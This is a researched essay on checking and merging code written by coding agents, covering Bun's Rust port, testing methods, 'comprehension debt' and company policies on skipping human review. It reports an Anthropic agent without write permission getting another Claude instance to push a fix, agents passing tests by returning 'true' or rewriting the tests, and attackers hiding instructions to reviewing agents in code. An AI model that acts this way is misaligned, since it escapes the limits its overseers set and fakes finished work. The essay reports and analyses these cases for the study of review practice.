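After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began round-the-clock fuzzing, in which a program feeds in generated input and watches for failures. The fuzzer has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times and prompted about 15 fixes, which people review. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 faults that remain in the last Zig release. He also says that Claude Code has used the port since June. Willison (2026) supports this, having found the unreleased version's number in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner adds that hardly anyone noticed the change.

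The port also drew criticism, including from Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. AkitaOnRails (2026), in *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written*, took Sumner's side and was most impressed that he had described a procedure rather than a single miraculous prompt. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Sumner just typed a request and merged the result, but it doesn't address the fact that nearly all the evidence comes from Sumner. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, employs him, and makes the model he used. The count of 19 covers only faults found and traced to the port within two months, in a program too large for anyone to have checked completely.

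Even if his account is right, few changes resemble this one. Sumner had a working program to copy, tests that didn't depend on the programming language, and years of knowledge of the original. Willison describes a similar project in which the makers of the Ladybird browser used AI to help move its JavaScript engine to Rust, also starting with parts that already had extensive tests. The free-shipping rule is new, so the shop has no earlier program that shows what a $50 order should cost.

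### Getting more out of tests

The simplest improvement is to have someone other than the coding agent decide the expected results. Before the agent starts, a person who knows the shipping rule can write down three: a $49.99 order pays for shipping, a $50 order ships free, and a $50.01 order ships free. She doesn't need to know how to read code. If the agent writes the tests, the approver can check the expected results against the shop's rules and strike out the wrong ones. A team could also have a second agent write tests from the rule alone, without seeing the first agent's code. This helps when the first agent has misread the rule, but if the requester typed "over $50" instead of "$50 or more", both agents will work from the wrong rule.

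It also helps to run a new test on the old code. If the test passes there too, it shows nothing about the change. Failing on the old code is only a minimum requirement, since *Done, But Still Working* cites work by Tan and colleagues in which wrong patches still got past tests that had failed before a fix and passed after it.

Boundary tests check the values on either side of each limit, where mistakes like the agent's `>` show up. Somebody has to know where the limits are to write these tests, and some limits don't appear in the code. For example, the refund function should reject negative amounts, but it has no check against zero.

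In property-based testing, a person states something that should always be true, and a tool generates many inputs to try to break it. For refunds, the property could be that an order's refunds never total more than the customer paid. If the tool makes two random refunds between $1 and $100 on a $100 order, they add up to more than $100 about half the time, so ten attempts would almost certainly expose the fault that the approver had to think of himself.

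The method does much worse on the shipping rule. "A larger order never costs more to ship" sounds sensible, but the faulty function satisfies it. "Every order of at least $50 ships free" is the right property, but the tool would have to try exactly $50 to expose the fault. With 100 random amounts between $0.01 and $100, the chance of that is about 1%, unless somebody sets the tool to test amounts around $50. A person must still choose properties that rule out the mistakes that matter, and know enough about the inputs to judge whether the tool is likely to trigger those mistakes.

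Mutation testing automatically puts small faults into the code and reports which ones no test detects. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this is more useful than trying to increase coverage. Their first set of new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 problems. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised this only to 198, while adding tests based on mutations raised it to 251. The whole process cost about $5 for each problem in which it exposed a wrong patch, so cost is not a major obstacle.

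Their system started from a human fix known to be right, so it could treat any mutation that behaved differently as wrong. An approver has only the agent's code, which may itself be wrong, so someone has to judge each surviving mutation. In the shipping example, that means deciding how much shipping to charge on an order of exactly $50, which the requester can do in seconds without knowing how to program. Other surviving mutations make no difference, but someone has to understand the code well enough to dismiss them.

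If a change is supposed to leave behaviour alone, a team can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and look for differences. Suppose the shop already had the correct shipping function and the agent was only tidying it. Comparing the two versions on every amount from $0.01 to $100 would take a moment and show a single difference, at $50. Such a comparison might also have warned the people who approved the 14 speed-ups that changed behaviour. But somebody must still know which differences the change was meant to make and whether the old version was right. Bun's port, for example, copied a counting mistake from the Zig code. The mistake did no visible harm until the smaller file-name list made it reachable.

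Formal proof is the most thorough check. A person or an agent writes a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do, and a tool checks a mathematical argument that the code meets it for every possible input. The specification for shipping could be that the charge is zero exactly when the total is at least 50. The agent's function can't be proved to meet that specification, because it charges for shipping when the total is exactly 50. But if the agent also writes the specification, and writes "greater than 50", the function can be proved to meet it and the customer is still charged, so somebody who knows the rule has to read the specification.

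For a function this small, the specification is about as long as the code, so a proof doesn't reduce how much the approver has to read. A proof saves much more reading when a short specification covers a lot of code. For example, "Refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid" is one sentence no matter how many functions handle refunds, and an approver who understood it could leave the proof to the tool.

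Bun's move to Rust applies a limited version of this idea. Rust's compiler checks certain rules about memory along every path through the code, including paths that no test takes. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer must ensure that some of these rules hold, so those blocks deserve a reader's attention first. The rules cover only some kinds of mistake, and the compiler accepted all four of the faults that Sumner describes in detail.

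A proof also covers only what the specification includes. For the payment retry, somebody might prove that a single call to `charge` never bills a card twice, assuming that the payment company recognises repeated keys. The proof would be correct, but a customer who pressed the button twice could still be billed twice, because nobody had specified that one order should lead to one charge.

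## Weighing the later cost of code that nobody understands

A change can do exactly what its requester wanted, pass thorough tests and still cause problems for the team later. Someone may have to extend the code, repair it or explain it to a customer, and will then need to know things about it that nobody had to know to merge it.

Programmers call this missing knowledge comprehension debt, but they define it differently. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines it as the gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone understands. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) defines it as the gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to maintain and modify it. Under Osmani's definition, every unread line adds to the debt, even in a script that its owner will delete tomorrow. Ahmad counts only knowledge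 that the team will need, so his definition is the better guide to how much extra work an unread merge might cause later.

### Who used the terms first

Osmani's essay appeared in March 2026, but the term is older. Ahmad credits it to a blog post of 30 September 2025 by the programmer Jason Gorman. By early November, *comprehension debt* (jduncan, 2025) had quoted Gorman's explanation that the debt arises when teams produce code faster than they can understand it.

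The origin of "cognitive debt" is less clear. Oertel and colleagues trace it to an EEG study of 54 people writing essays, in which ChatGPT users showed the weakest neural connectivity and felt the least ownership of their work. In that study, the term meant a decline in one person's mental engagement. LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You're only measuring one* says that Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, first applied the term to software in October 2025 while teaching a course on startups. But Storey may not have been the first, because on 8 October Willison (2025) posted a passage by Simon Højberg about the "cognitive debt of LLM-laden coding".

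Storey (2026) doesn't claim to have been the first to use the term "cognitive debt", which she describes in *Cognitive Debt* as "gaining traction recently". Her post did a lot to spread the term, and Willison (2026) called the post the best explanation he had seen. Osmani uses the two terms interchangeably, while Storey reserves "cognitive debt" for what a whole team has lost.

### A points scheme that works for six weeks

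Suppose the online shop decides to reward regular customers. The requester types, "Give customers one point for every dollar they spend, and let them exchange 100 points for $5 off." The agent's pull request includes this:

```python
POINTS_PER_DOLLAR = 1

def points_balance(customer):
    spent = sum(order.total for order in customer.paid_orders)
    return spent * POINTS_PER_DOLLAR - customer.points_used
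```

The approver doesn't read the code. He places a $100 order on a test copy of the shop, sees 100 points appear, confirms that the required check has passed, and merges the change. For six weeks customers earn and spend points, and every balance is right.

Then the shop decides to give double points during the holidays. A developer who wasn't involved in the original change looks for the rate, finds `POINTS_PER_DOLLAR = 1` and changes it to 2. A test that expected 100 points from a $100 order now fails, so she changes it to expect 200, which is what the shop is promising. A colleague approves both edits within a minute.

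Neither of them knows that the shop doesn't store customers' balances. The function recalculates a balance each time from everything the customer has bought, so the new rate applies to old orders too. A customer with $400 of past orders goes from 400 points to 800. Another who has spent the same amount but already used 300 points goes from 100 to 500, so the mistake doesn't always look like a doubling. If the shop has 10,000 customers with an average of $400 in past orders, it has given away points worth $200,000.

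Few customers complain about discounts that are too large, so the shop finds out only in the evening, when the day's discounts come to several times the usual amount. The developer then changes the rate back, which cuts the first customer's 800 points to 400. She has already spent 600, so her balance is −200. Everyone who ordered that day also loses the second point that the shop promised.

The obvious lasting fix is to store each customer's balance and add to it with every order. But customers could then return everything they bought and keep the points, unless somebody also changes the refund code. At present, refunding an order removes it from `paid_orders`, and its points disappear with it. The agent chose the calculation because of this, but nobody recorded the reason.

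Reading the original change would have taken a few minutes. The developer could also have read the three lines below the rate she was editing, so the unread merge was not the only cause. But she had little reason to look, because the scheme had worked for six weeks and her edit did what she expected in the one case the test covered. The team's ignorance did no harm until somebody had to change the code, and until then nothing in the shop's sales figures or test results could have revealed it.

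### Debt in the code, the team and the records

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of debt by where they lie. Technical debt is in the code, in shortcuts that make it harder to change. Cognitive debt is in people, and it grows as a team loses its shared understanding of how a system works. Intent debt is in the team's documents, where goals, limits and reasons are missing or out of date.

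The points function has little technical debt, although a strict reviewer might object that a single permanent rate makes a temporary offer awkward. The cognitive debt was that nobody knew the shop recalculated balances from old orders. The intent debt was the missing note about refunds. Storey argues that these problems make each other worse, since people can't accurately understand a system when nobody recorded the reasons behind it, and people who misunderstand a system write worse code for it. The repair that lets customers keep points on returned goods would be an example.

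The distinction helps a team choose the right remedy. Storey describes a student team that, by the seventh or eighth week of her course, couldn't make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code. But when she questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together, and they would not have learned this by tidying the code.

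Under her definition, a team can avoid debt even if no single person understands the whole system, as long as the team shares enough understanding to change it safely. If the shop's approver had merged the points scheme unread but the requester knew how it worked, the team could have asked her about the holiday offer. The team would have taken on debt only when the requester left or forgot how the scheme worked.

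### What the studies can and cannot show

The firmest evidence is that good results can hide poor understanding. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which people performed better with Copilot but understood the codebase no better. A manager who sees faster work and more passing tests therefore can't conclude that anybody understands the code better, though the result doesn't mean that Copilot left participants knowing less than they would have known without it. Participants who understood the code better inspected and revised it more often, but the experiment doesn't show whether checking taught them more or whether people who understood the code were readier to check it.

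Evidence that the cost comes later is weaker because it is self-reported. Ahmad analysed 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden, who spent eight weeks building an app in teams of four to six and could use any AI tools. He found four habits that left students understanding too little. Some accepted code without knowing why it worked. Others took code from a chatbot that couldn't see the rest of their project and then struggled to fit it in. Some relied on AI until they stopped working things out for themselves, and some lacked the knowledge to recognise wrong answers.

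The first habit is the most like merging code unread. Ahmad describes students who accepted code in one two-week stage and got stuck when they had to change it in a later one. But the student he quotes on this had trouble with the "simplest syntax of language", whereas the shop's developer could program well and lacked only one fact about one function. Ahmad didn't grade the diaries, so the students had less reason to flatter themselves. However, he didn't examine their code, test what they understood, or report how many of them had each habit.

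Professionals describe something similar. Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build coding agents and related tools for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). One said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up on reading them. Another said you keep moving if generated code works, but when you later want to reorganise it "you have no way to begin". A third knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but went on because he felt he had no choice.

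These people knowingly put off understanding the code, but Osmani thinks the debt often builds up without anybody deciding to take it on, through hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and another pull request was waiting. Both accounts are believable, but they call for different responses, because a team can list what it skipped and return to it only if it knows it skipped something.

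The interviewees build agents for a living, so their admissions about agents' faults are more convincing than the same complaints from a sceptic. However, 15 of the 20 worked at large technology companies, and none of them had measured the effects of leaving code unread.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest collection of accounts. It reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and reports slower debugging, small changes that cause unexpected failures, engineers who avoid parts of the system, and newcomers who can't find anyone to explain a decision. One source contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does, but the review offers no measurements to support the comparison.

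Tavantzis and colleagues wanted to describe what practitioners say, so they chose not to report how often each complaint came up. Their search terms included "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so they were unlikely to find a team that merged unread code for a year and had no trouble. The sources also influenced one another. More of them date from March 2026, the month after Storey's post, than from any other month. The review quotes a phrase about engineers wrongly blaming technical debt that matches Storey's description of the student team word for word, and Osmani retells the same story. More of this literature is therefore based on a single team from a university course than a reader might suppose.

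None of these studies followed merged changes over time and compared those somebody had read with those nobody had, so they don't show how much repair time or how many failures an unread merge adds. The web game experiment comes closest to measuring later work. In it, students who had used an agent extended their small programs about as well as the others. A proper comparison would be difficult. Teams probably read their riskiest changes most carefully, so the changes they read might fail more often than the ones they didn't. Researchers would also have to decide what caused each failure, and in the points scheme two careless merges contributed to a single failure.

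### Whether it behaves like a debt

Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992 to describe teams that ship immature code to gain speed now and risk being slowed down later. Some practitioners think the newer version, cognitive debt, is just poor discipline. In *Cognitive Debt Revisited*, Storey (2026) reports that Michael Würsch and others argue that clear specifications, rigorous reviews and good documentation should prevent the loss of knowledge. She agrees in principle but replies that the incentives have shifted. Agents make new code so easy to produce, she argues, that even a disciplined team has to slow down deliberately to keep up with what it has merged.

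A more serious problem with the metaphor is that incomplete understanding is normal. Storey points out that developers have long used libraries they haven't read and copied solutions from websites without understanding them. Most of that ignorance did no harm. She thinks the gap in understanding can now grow faster and is harder to detect.

Unlike a bank loan, comprehension debt also has no set amount or due date, and it may never come due. If the shop had dropped its points scheme after a month, the unread function would have caused no trouble, because nobody needs to understand deleted code. The same is true of a prototype or a weekend project, provided somebody does throw it away.

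Suppose, for illustration, that reading the points change properly takes 10 minutes at the merge, and working it out from scratch later takes two hours. Judged on time alone, reading it at the merge is worthwhile if the chance that somebody will need that knowledge is above 10/120, or about 8%, and waiting makes sense if the chance is lower. The chance is surely above 8% for a function that decides how much customers pay, but it may well be below that for a one-off report.

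Merging code that nobody understands usually risks more than lost time. If skipping those 10 minutes of reading raises the chance of a $20,000 mistake by one percentage point, the expected loss is $200, which is more than 10 minutes of most people's work costs. Reading the code gives only partial protection, because an approver who understood the function in October may have forgotten it by December, and the team may have to learn it again.

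The person who saves time by approving code without understanding it is often not the one who has to deal with it later, either. The shop's approver saved ten minutes, and a developer he may never have spoken to spent her evening dealing with the consequences. A team that measures how fast each person merges changes would rate him as more efficient than her.

### Letting a later agent repay it

Perhaps people don't need to understand the code themselves, because an agent can explain or repair it when needed. Understanding Data's *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable* (2026) accepts most of Osmani's description of the debt but objects that "debt you can refinance at zero percent is not really debt". Haldar's *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* also resists the pessimism and calls the whole idea "a lament".

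The argument works well for the points scheme. Before changing the rate, the developer could have asked an agent what would happen to existing balances, and any capable agent would have read the function and told her, probably in less than a minute. If explanations like that cut the two hours of later study to 15 minutes, reading in advance would save time only when the chance of needing the knowledge was above 10/15, or 67%. On time alone, most code would then be better left unread until somebody needed to understand it.

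One builder of agents told Lyu and colleagues that when people can't understand the code behind a bug, he has an AI analyse and fix the bug, then runs the existing tests. Another expects teams to stop preserving particular code. They would keep the specifications, tests and infrastructure, and have an agent write the program again when they need a new version. Lyu and colleagues call this regenerative software. An interviewee compared distrust of AI-written code to the early distrust of compilers, which faded until most programmers stopped writing machine code.

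In a follow-up survey of 80 people who build such agents, 67.1% rated regenerating software as effective, but only 53.9% said the same of returning maintenance to AI. That was the lowest rating of the 12 practices surveyed, even though these respondents have more reason than most people to believe in the idea.

The approver's problem with the web server's time limit is one reason for doubt. The developer thought she was only changing a rate, so she had no question about old orders. If she had asked the agent to make the change, nobody on the team could have predicted whether it would notice the problem or edit the same line and the same test.

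An agent can also explain what the code does without knowing what the shop wants. If customers have spent points they should never have had, someone must decide whether to write off the negative balances, and reading the code won't settle that. Storey warns that when nobody has recorded the goals and reasons, agents, too, take longer and may produce solutions that are technically correct but miss the point. A later agent can therefore explain the code with little effort, but its explanation may leave out what the team most needs.

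Regenerating the program has a similar weakness. Osmani argues that a specification leaves many decisions to whoever writes the code, so two engineers working from the same one will produce programs that behave differently. "One point for every dollar" fits a program that calculates the balance each time and one that stores it. If a new version switched from calculating to storing, customers could start keeping points on returned goods, and the tests would fail only if one of them covered refunds. The comparison with compilers is also inexact. A compiler follows the rules of its language, but an interviewee complained that the same model with the same set-up could get different scores on two runs.

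The deeper objection is that a team that lets an agent repair code nobody understands will understand it no better afterwards, and will need the agent again for the next fault. Lyu and colleagues describe this as bypassing the debt rather than repaying it. They also found that an agent's behaviour can change when its provider updates the model, even if the team has changed nothing. If the agent is unavailable or keeps getting a repair wrong, the team has nobody who can fix the code, and it will probably discover this during an outage.

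### Finding what nobody knows

A team can't measure its comprehension debt by examining the code, because the debt consists of what people don't know. Osmani says that none of the usual measures capture it, and that speed, test coverage and the standard measures of software delivery can all look healthy. According to one source in the Tavantzis review, the debt should eventually show up as slower repairs and more changes that cause failures. Both claims can be true if the measures worsen only after the damage has begun. In the shop, they would have looked perfect for six weeks. Even when the measures worsen, a team can't tell the cause from them alone, because tired staff or a bad supplier can also slow repairs.

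Older tools estimate who knows a piece of code from who wrote it, and warn of a low "bus factor" when that knowledge would be lost if one or two people left. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that AI-generated code makes these estimates invalid. For example, the shop's version history might name the requester as the author of the points function even though she has never seen it.

People's behaviour provides earlier clues. Storey suggests watching for developers who are reluctant to touch part of the system, newcomers who take unusually long to become useful, and colleagues who no longer know whom to ask. In her view, the reliable sign is surprise, when somebody makes a change and gets a result they didn't expect. So even a harmless surprise, such as an odd balance on the test copy of the shop, is worth investigating.

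Testing whether people understand the code is better than waiting for signs that they don't. One practitioner in the review proposes a quarterly audit. The team picks the files that change most often, checks which of them AI wrote, and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. The team would be wise to ask for a prediction as well as an explanation. "What happens to a customer with 400 points if we double the rate?" takes a minute to answer, and the shop could have asked it in the second week. Ahmad suggests recording how long people need to explain a piece of code and how hard they find it to modify. Another source suggests counting how many of a system's rules exist for reasons nobody knows.

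Nobody has yet shown that any of these measures predicts later trouble, and Tavantzis and colleagues call for research to test whether they do. They also advise against scoring individuals. An engineer whose pay depends on appearing to understand the code has a reason to hide the gaps in understanding that the audit is meant to find.

### Reducing the debt

The cheapest remedy is to write down reasons while somebody still knows them. Many teams keep short decision records, which state what they decided, why, and what they rejected. For the points scheme, two sentences would have been enough:

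> We calculate points from a customer's paid orders instead of storing a balance, so that refunding an order removes its points. Changing the rate will therefore also change the points on old orders.

The agent could have drafted the first sentence from its own session, and anyone could have added the second with a moment's thought. Storey reports that some practitioners consider such records a waste of effort because a team can reconstruct what it needs later. A team can reconstruct how this function works, but why it works that way is harder to recover, and a developer in a hurry may not realise there was a reason. A record helps only if people come across it, so this one belongs in a comment next to the rate.

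In a walkthrough, a developer explains to her colleagues code that she didn't write. This takes more of people's time than a written note, but it exposes gaps that can go unnoticed in a note. Anyone who had to explain the points function aloud would have reached the words `paid_orders`, and a colleague might have asked what happens to old orders. Storey recommends these sessions for sharing knowledge, not for producing documentation.

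Rewriting code is another way to learn it. One of Ahmad's students rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it. Some practitioners have pairs of developers retype a complicated generated algorithm and discuss it as they go. Storey suggests having an agent build a feature again with different tests or a different design, now that code takes so little effort to produce. Comparing a stored balance with a calculated one would teach a developer a lot about refunds, but only if she reads the second version before merging it.

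AI-written explanations can also hide a lack of understanding. Willison reports that Nathan Baschez asks the model for two versions of its plan, a technical one for the model and an entertaining essay to build his own intuition. Oertel and colleagues mention a study of 16 people in which a graph of an agent-written project shifted developers' attention towards how its components relate, which an ordinary diff shows poorly. Both are sensible ways to start learning, but Storey cautions against producing documents that suggest someone understands the code when nobody has done the work, because they make the lack of understanding harder to notice.

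No team has time to do all this for everything it merges, so it has to choose which code somebody must understand. The amount of AI-written code is a poor guide. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that people can delegate a lot and build up little debt if they check and explain the results, while a single opaque component can create a large debt if it is critical. One practitioner in the Tavantzis review singles out code that handles logins, payments, data deletion and changes to a database's structure as needing a human owner. Another maps where code is both messy and poorly understood, on the theory that a hurried fix there is the most likely to spread damage.

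For the shop, such a list would include payments, refunds and the points balance, and it should name two people for each so that one can be away. It would leave out the page that displays the points in a coloured badge. The team might have left the points balance off the list in the first week, when it looked like a minor marketing feature. It belongs there because customers can spend their points, which the team could have seen from the feature request alone.

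## Deciding which changes may be merged without a person reading them

The page that shows the points badge isn't on the shop's list of code that somebody must understand. The team still has to decide whether a person must read each pull request that changes the page or whether an automated reviewer's approval is enough.

Monperrus thinks the automated approval is enough for most changes and that "requiring more is waste". He believes his June 2026 paper is the first to argue for ending mandatory human review altogether.

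### Monperrus's case

Most organisations that adopt coding agents begin by having an agent write the code and a person approve it. Monperrus thinks this only looks cautious. The reviewer sees plausible code and passing tests, doesn't have the energy to look for subtle faults, and approves. The organisation then believes that somebody has checked the code, an assurance Monperrus calls "illusory". Agents also add to the queue of changes awaiting review, so reviewers hurry, and the organisation loses much of the agent's speed without getting a careful reading.

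He would have an independent agent review every change and call in a person only when its confidence is low or the change crosses a risk threshold. He argues that this would save time. By his figures, developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and changes routinely wait more than a day for it. His best argument is that as automated reviewers improve, a human reader finds fewer of the remaining faults but takes just as long, so at some point reading stops being worthwhile. He thinks routine changes have already reached that point, but he can't show this because he doesn't estimate how many faults human readers still catch or how much harm those faults would do.

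His evidence that agents can do the reviewing is weak. He presents no new data and relies on SWE-bench, where the share of tasks solved rose from 1.7% to more than 70% in about two years. Apart from the benchmark's flaws, those scores measure how well agents write fixes, not how well they judge them. His evidence on reviewing itself comes mainly from studies from 2022 and 2023 of models that comment on code. Today's agents are much better than those models, but good comments don't guarantee a correct decision. A reviewer could make ten useful comments about the payment retry and still approve it with the double charge in place. His source for the claim that reviews of agent-written code become rubber stamps is the 2015 paper on Microsoft, which predates coding agents.

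"Illusory" is also too strong, because people in the mutation experiment still found about two-thirds of the faults in unfamiliar code. A hurried approver would probably do worse, but that could be a reason either to read fewer changes and read them properly, or to read none.

His plan to spread knowledge through explanations on demand doesn't help people who don't know they have anything to ask, such as the developer who doubled the points rate.

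He concedes that an agent may overlook the kind of fault that its own family of models tends to write, so he suggests using several independent reviewers, perhaps built on different models, and requiring all of them to approve a change. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, three reviewers together miss 0.4³, or 6.4%. If they all misread the request in the same way, they still miss 40%. Requiring agreement also holds up more good changes. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of good changes, 27% of good changes will draw at least one objection, which somebody has to sort out.

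Monperrus also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or other text in the code, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

He leaves to people high-risk changes, regulated code (where a named person must be legally accountable), and any change whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The last category could be very large. It includes the free-shipping fault if the requester typed "over $50" and the shop's actual rule was never written down. A team can't easily set such changes aside in advance, because an agent won't detect that a requirement it has never seen is missing.

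### Anthropic's risk tiers

*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, describes which code people there no longer read. The account is unusually detailed, but it is also partly advertising, because Anthropic sells the agent that writes most of its code. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", and some entire codebases require strict human approval. When somebody opens a pull request, several agents review it, each looking for one narrow kind of problem. Anthropic logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people check a sample weighted towards the riskier changes. A new automated reviewer begins in "shadow mode", posting comments while people still decide what to approve, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes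 past it.

Clinton reports that 54% of pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%. He attributes the rise to growing confidence in the findings, now that Anthropic requires agents to prove each one. The figure doesn't show how many comments led to a fix, or what the agents missed. He also reports a more informative figure, that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, because whatever checks Anthropic had at the time let all of those bugs through, but the new checks would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

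Clinton describes one case where human review was useful. An agent that investigates failures at Anthropic has no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude instance that did have permission to push a fix. A person caught this at review, but the fix might have gone through if the only approver had been another agent. Clinton concludes that limits should apply to what an agent can reach, including other agents, and shouldn't depend on its instructions.

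Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, has described a rule that sounds much stricter. According to O'Reilly, which hosted her talk, engineers at Anthropic must "for now" understand every line an agent writes, because otherwise they can't rule out unknown security holes or respond quickly to incidents. Wu probably spoke in spring 2026, since O'Reilly's undated article discusses the release of a review product that Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced on 9 March. Clinton's article, also undated, is probably from summer 2026 or later, since it mentions Claude Tag, a tool that Willison still called new in July.

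The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Wu's rule applies mainly to the engineer who opens the pull request. She said that this engineer owns the change and any bugs that appear after release, while for most changes the human reviewer only skims for design problems and assumes the code works. Anthropic had therefore relaxed what it asked of approvers but still asked requesters to understand everything.

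Later accounts suggest that the requester's duty has become harder to keep. On 3 June, Fung wrote in *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) that people on the Claude Code team review changes where their expertise matters, such as legal risk and security-sensitive code. She also advised people with questions about a change to ask Claude before looking for its author, although an engineer who understood every line would be the obvious person to ask. In July, Willison reported in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) that Claude Tag, which people use through the chat program Slack, was landing 65% of the team's product pull requests. He added that people still reviewed critical changes by hand, while the team relied increasingly on automated review elsewhere. Following Wu's rule at that volume would take a lot of reading, though neither account shows that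 Anthropic has dropped it.

Anthropic now sells this arrangement to others. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) describes a product, released in November, that approves changes under a policy the customer writes in plain language. With the right settings, a change can be merged without human involvement. Anthropic warns that the product may miss bugs and security holes, and advises customers to start by letting it observe.

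In support, Anthropic says its Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests between June and September, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked this. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in total (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process, so the figures don't show how well that review would work alone.

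### What other companies let through

*AI is approving our pull requests*, by the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that agents drive more than 93% of pull requests in the company's two main codebases and that over 19% merge with automatic approval and no human reviewer. Intercom is describing its own decision to allow this. Separate agents check, among other things, whether the description makes sense, whether the diff matches it and whether the logic is right. They do not approve large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human reviewer. The person who ships a change remains accountable for it and is expected to watch it go live.

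Intercom says that its downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. It also reports a revert rate of 0.53% for AI-written backend code, against 5.39% for code written by people, and treats this as evidence for its automated approvals. But these rates compare code by who wrote it rather than how it was approved. If agents drive 93% of pull requests and only 19% are approved automatically, people must still approve about four in five of the agent-driven ones. The low revert rate may mostly describe code that a person approved. People may also have written the harder changes themselves.

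Intercom's first trial covered just over 100 automatically approved changes, with no reverts. At a true revert rate of 0.53%, 100 changes would produce no reverts about 59% of the time, so the trial was too small to reliably distinguish a good approver from a slightly worse one. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports 500 automatic approvals at Customer.io without a production incident. That is better evidence, but it is still consistent with an incident rate of up to about 0.6%. That rate is fine for changes to a coloured badge but might not be for payment code.

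Vercel, which sells web hosting and AI development tools, has gone further in one large codebase. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that average merge time fell from 29 hours to 10.9. The codebase includes the company's marketing site and documentation, but also its sign-up flow.

Meta's RADAR system is for low-risk changes only. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) explains that a language model looks for signs of safety and risk and must reach a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 before a change can skip human review. A score of 8 means an 80% chance of being right only if somebody has compared the scores with what happened afterwards. In November, InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project,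 had adopted a similar system for its own maintainers' pull requests. Limiting it to maintainers makes sense because a stranger could hide instructions to the reviewer in a contribution.

At Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, people still review the changes that an agent writes without supervision. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges grew to about 2.5 times their earlier level, while incidents grew to 2.9 times theirs, from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026. Human review didn't stop incidents from growing with the number of changes. Intercom's downtime fell over a similar period, but the two companies differ in so many ways that neither result isolates the effect of having people read the changes.

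After a misconfigured role interrupted one of its cloud services in December 2025, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to production systems. This adds a human check but doesn't require anyone to read code. Fortune (2026) relayed a better-known but less reliable report that Amazon's retail division would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false.

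### Software built with almost no human reading

A team at OpenAI used Codex, a coding agent the company sells, to build an internal product without writing any code by hand. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the codebase reached about a million lines in five months through roughly 1,500 pull requests, or more than 650 lines per pull request on average. People may review these changes but don't have to, and agents often merge their own. The team puts its effort into rules that a program can enforce, such as which parts of the code may depend on which others.

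Lopopolo defends having few checks that can block a merge, arguing that when agents produce work much faster than people can review it, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This policy is reasonable for an internal product whose hundreds of users can report faults to the people who built it, but not for code that charges customers' cards.

Skipping review still left people with work. The team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor code that agents had copied from one place to another. Background agents now do much of this cleanup, and people can review most of their repairs in under a minute. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows whether such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.

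The AI team at StrongDM, a security company, forbids human code review, which OpenAI leaves optional. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's rule as "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People call this a dark factory, after plants where robots work with the lights off. In software, "dark" means that no person reads the diff (Osmani, *Software Factories, Light and Dark*).

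McCarthy's team found early on that ordinary tests weren't enough, because an agent could satisfy a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", or by rewriting the test. The team therefore writes scenarios describing what users should be able to do, and often stores them outside the codebase. It also built working copies of services such as Slack and Google Drive, so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and try failures that would be dangerous to test on the real services. A language model helps judge the results, and the team estimates what share of all runs would satisfy the user.

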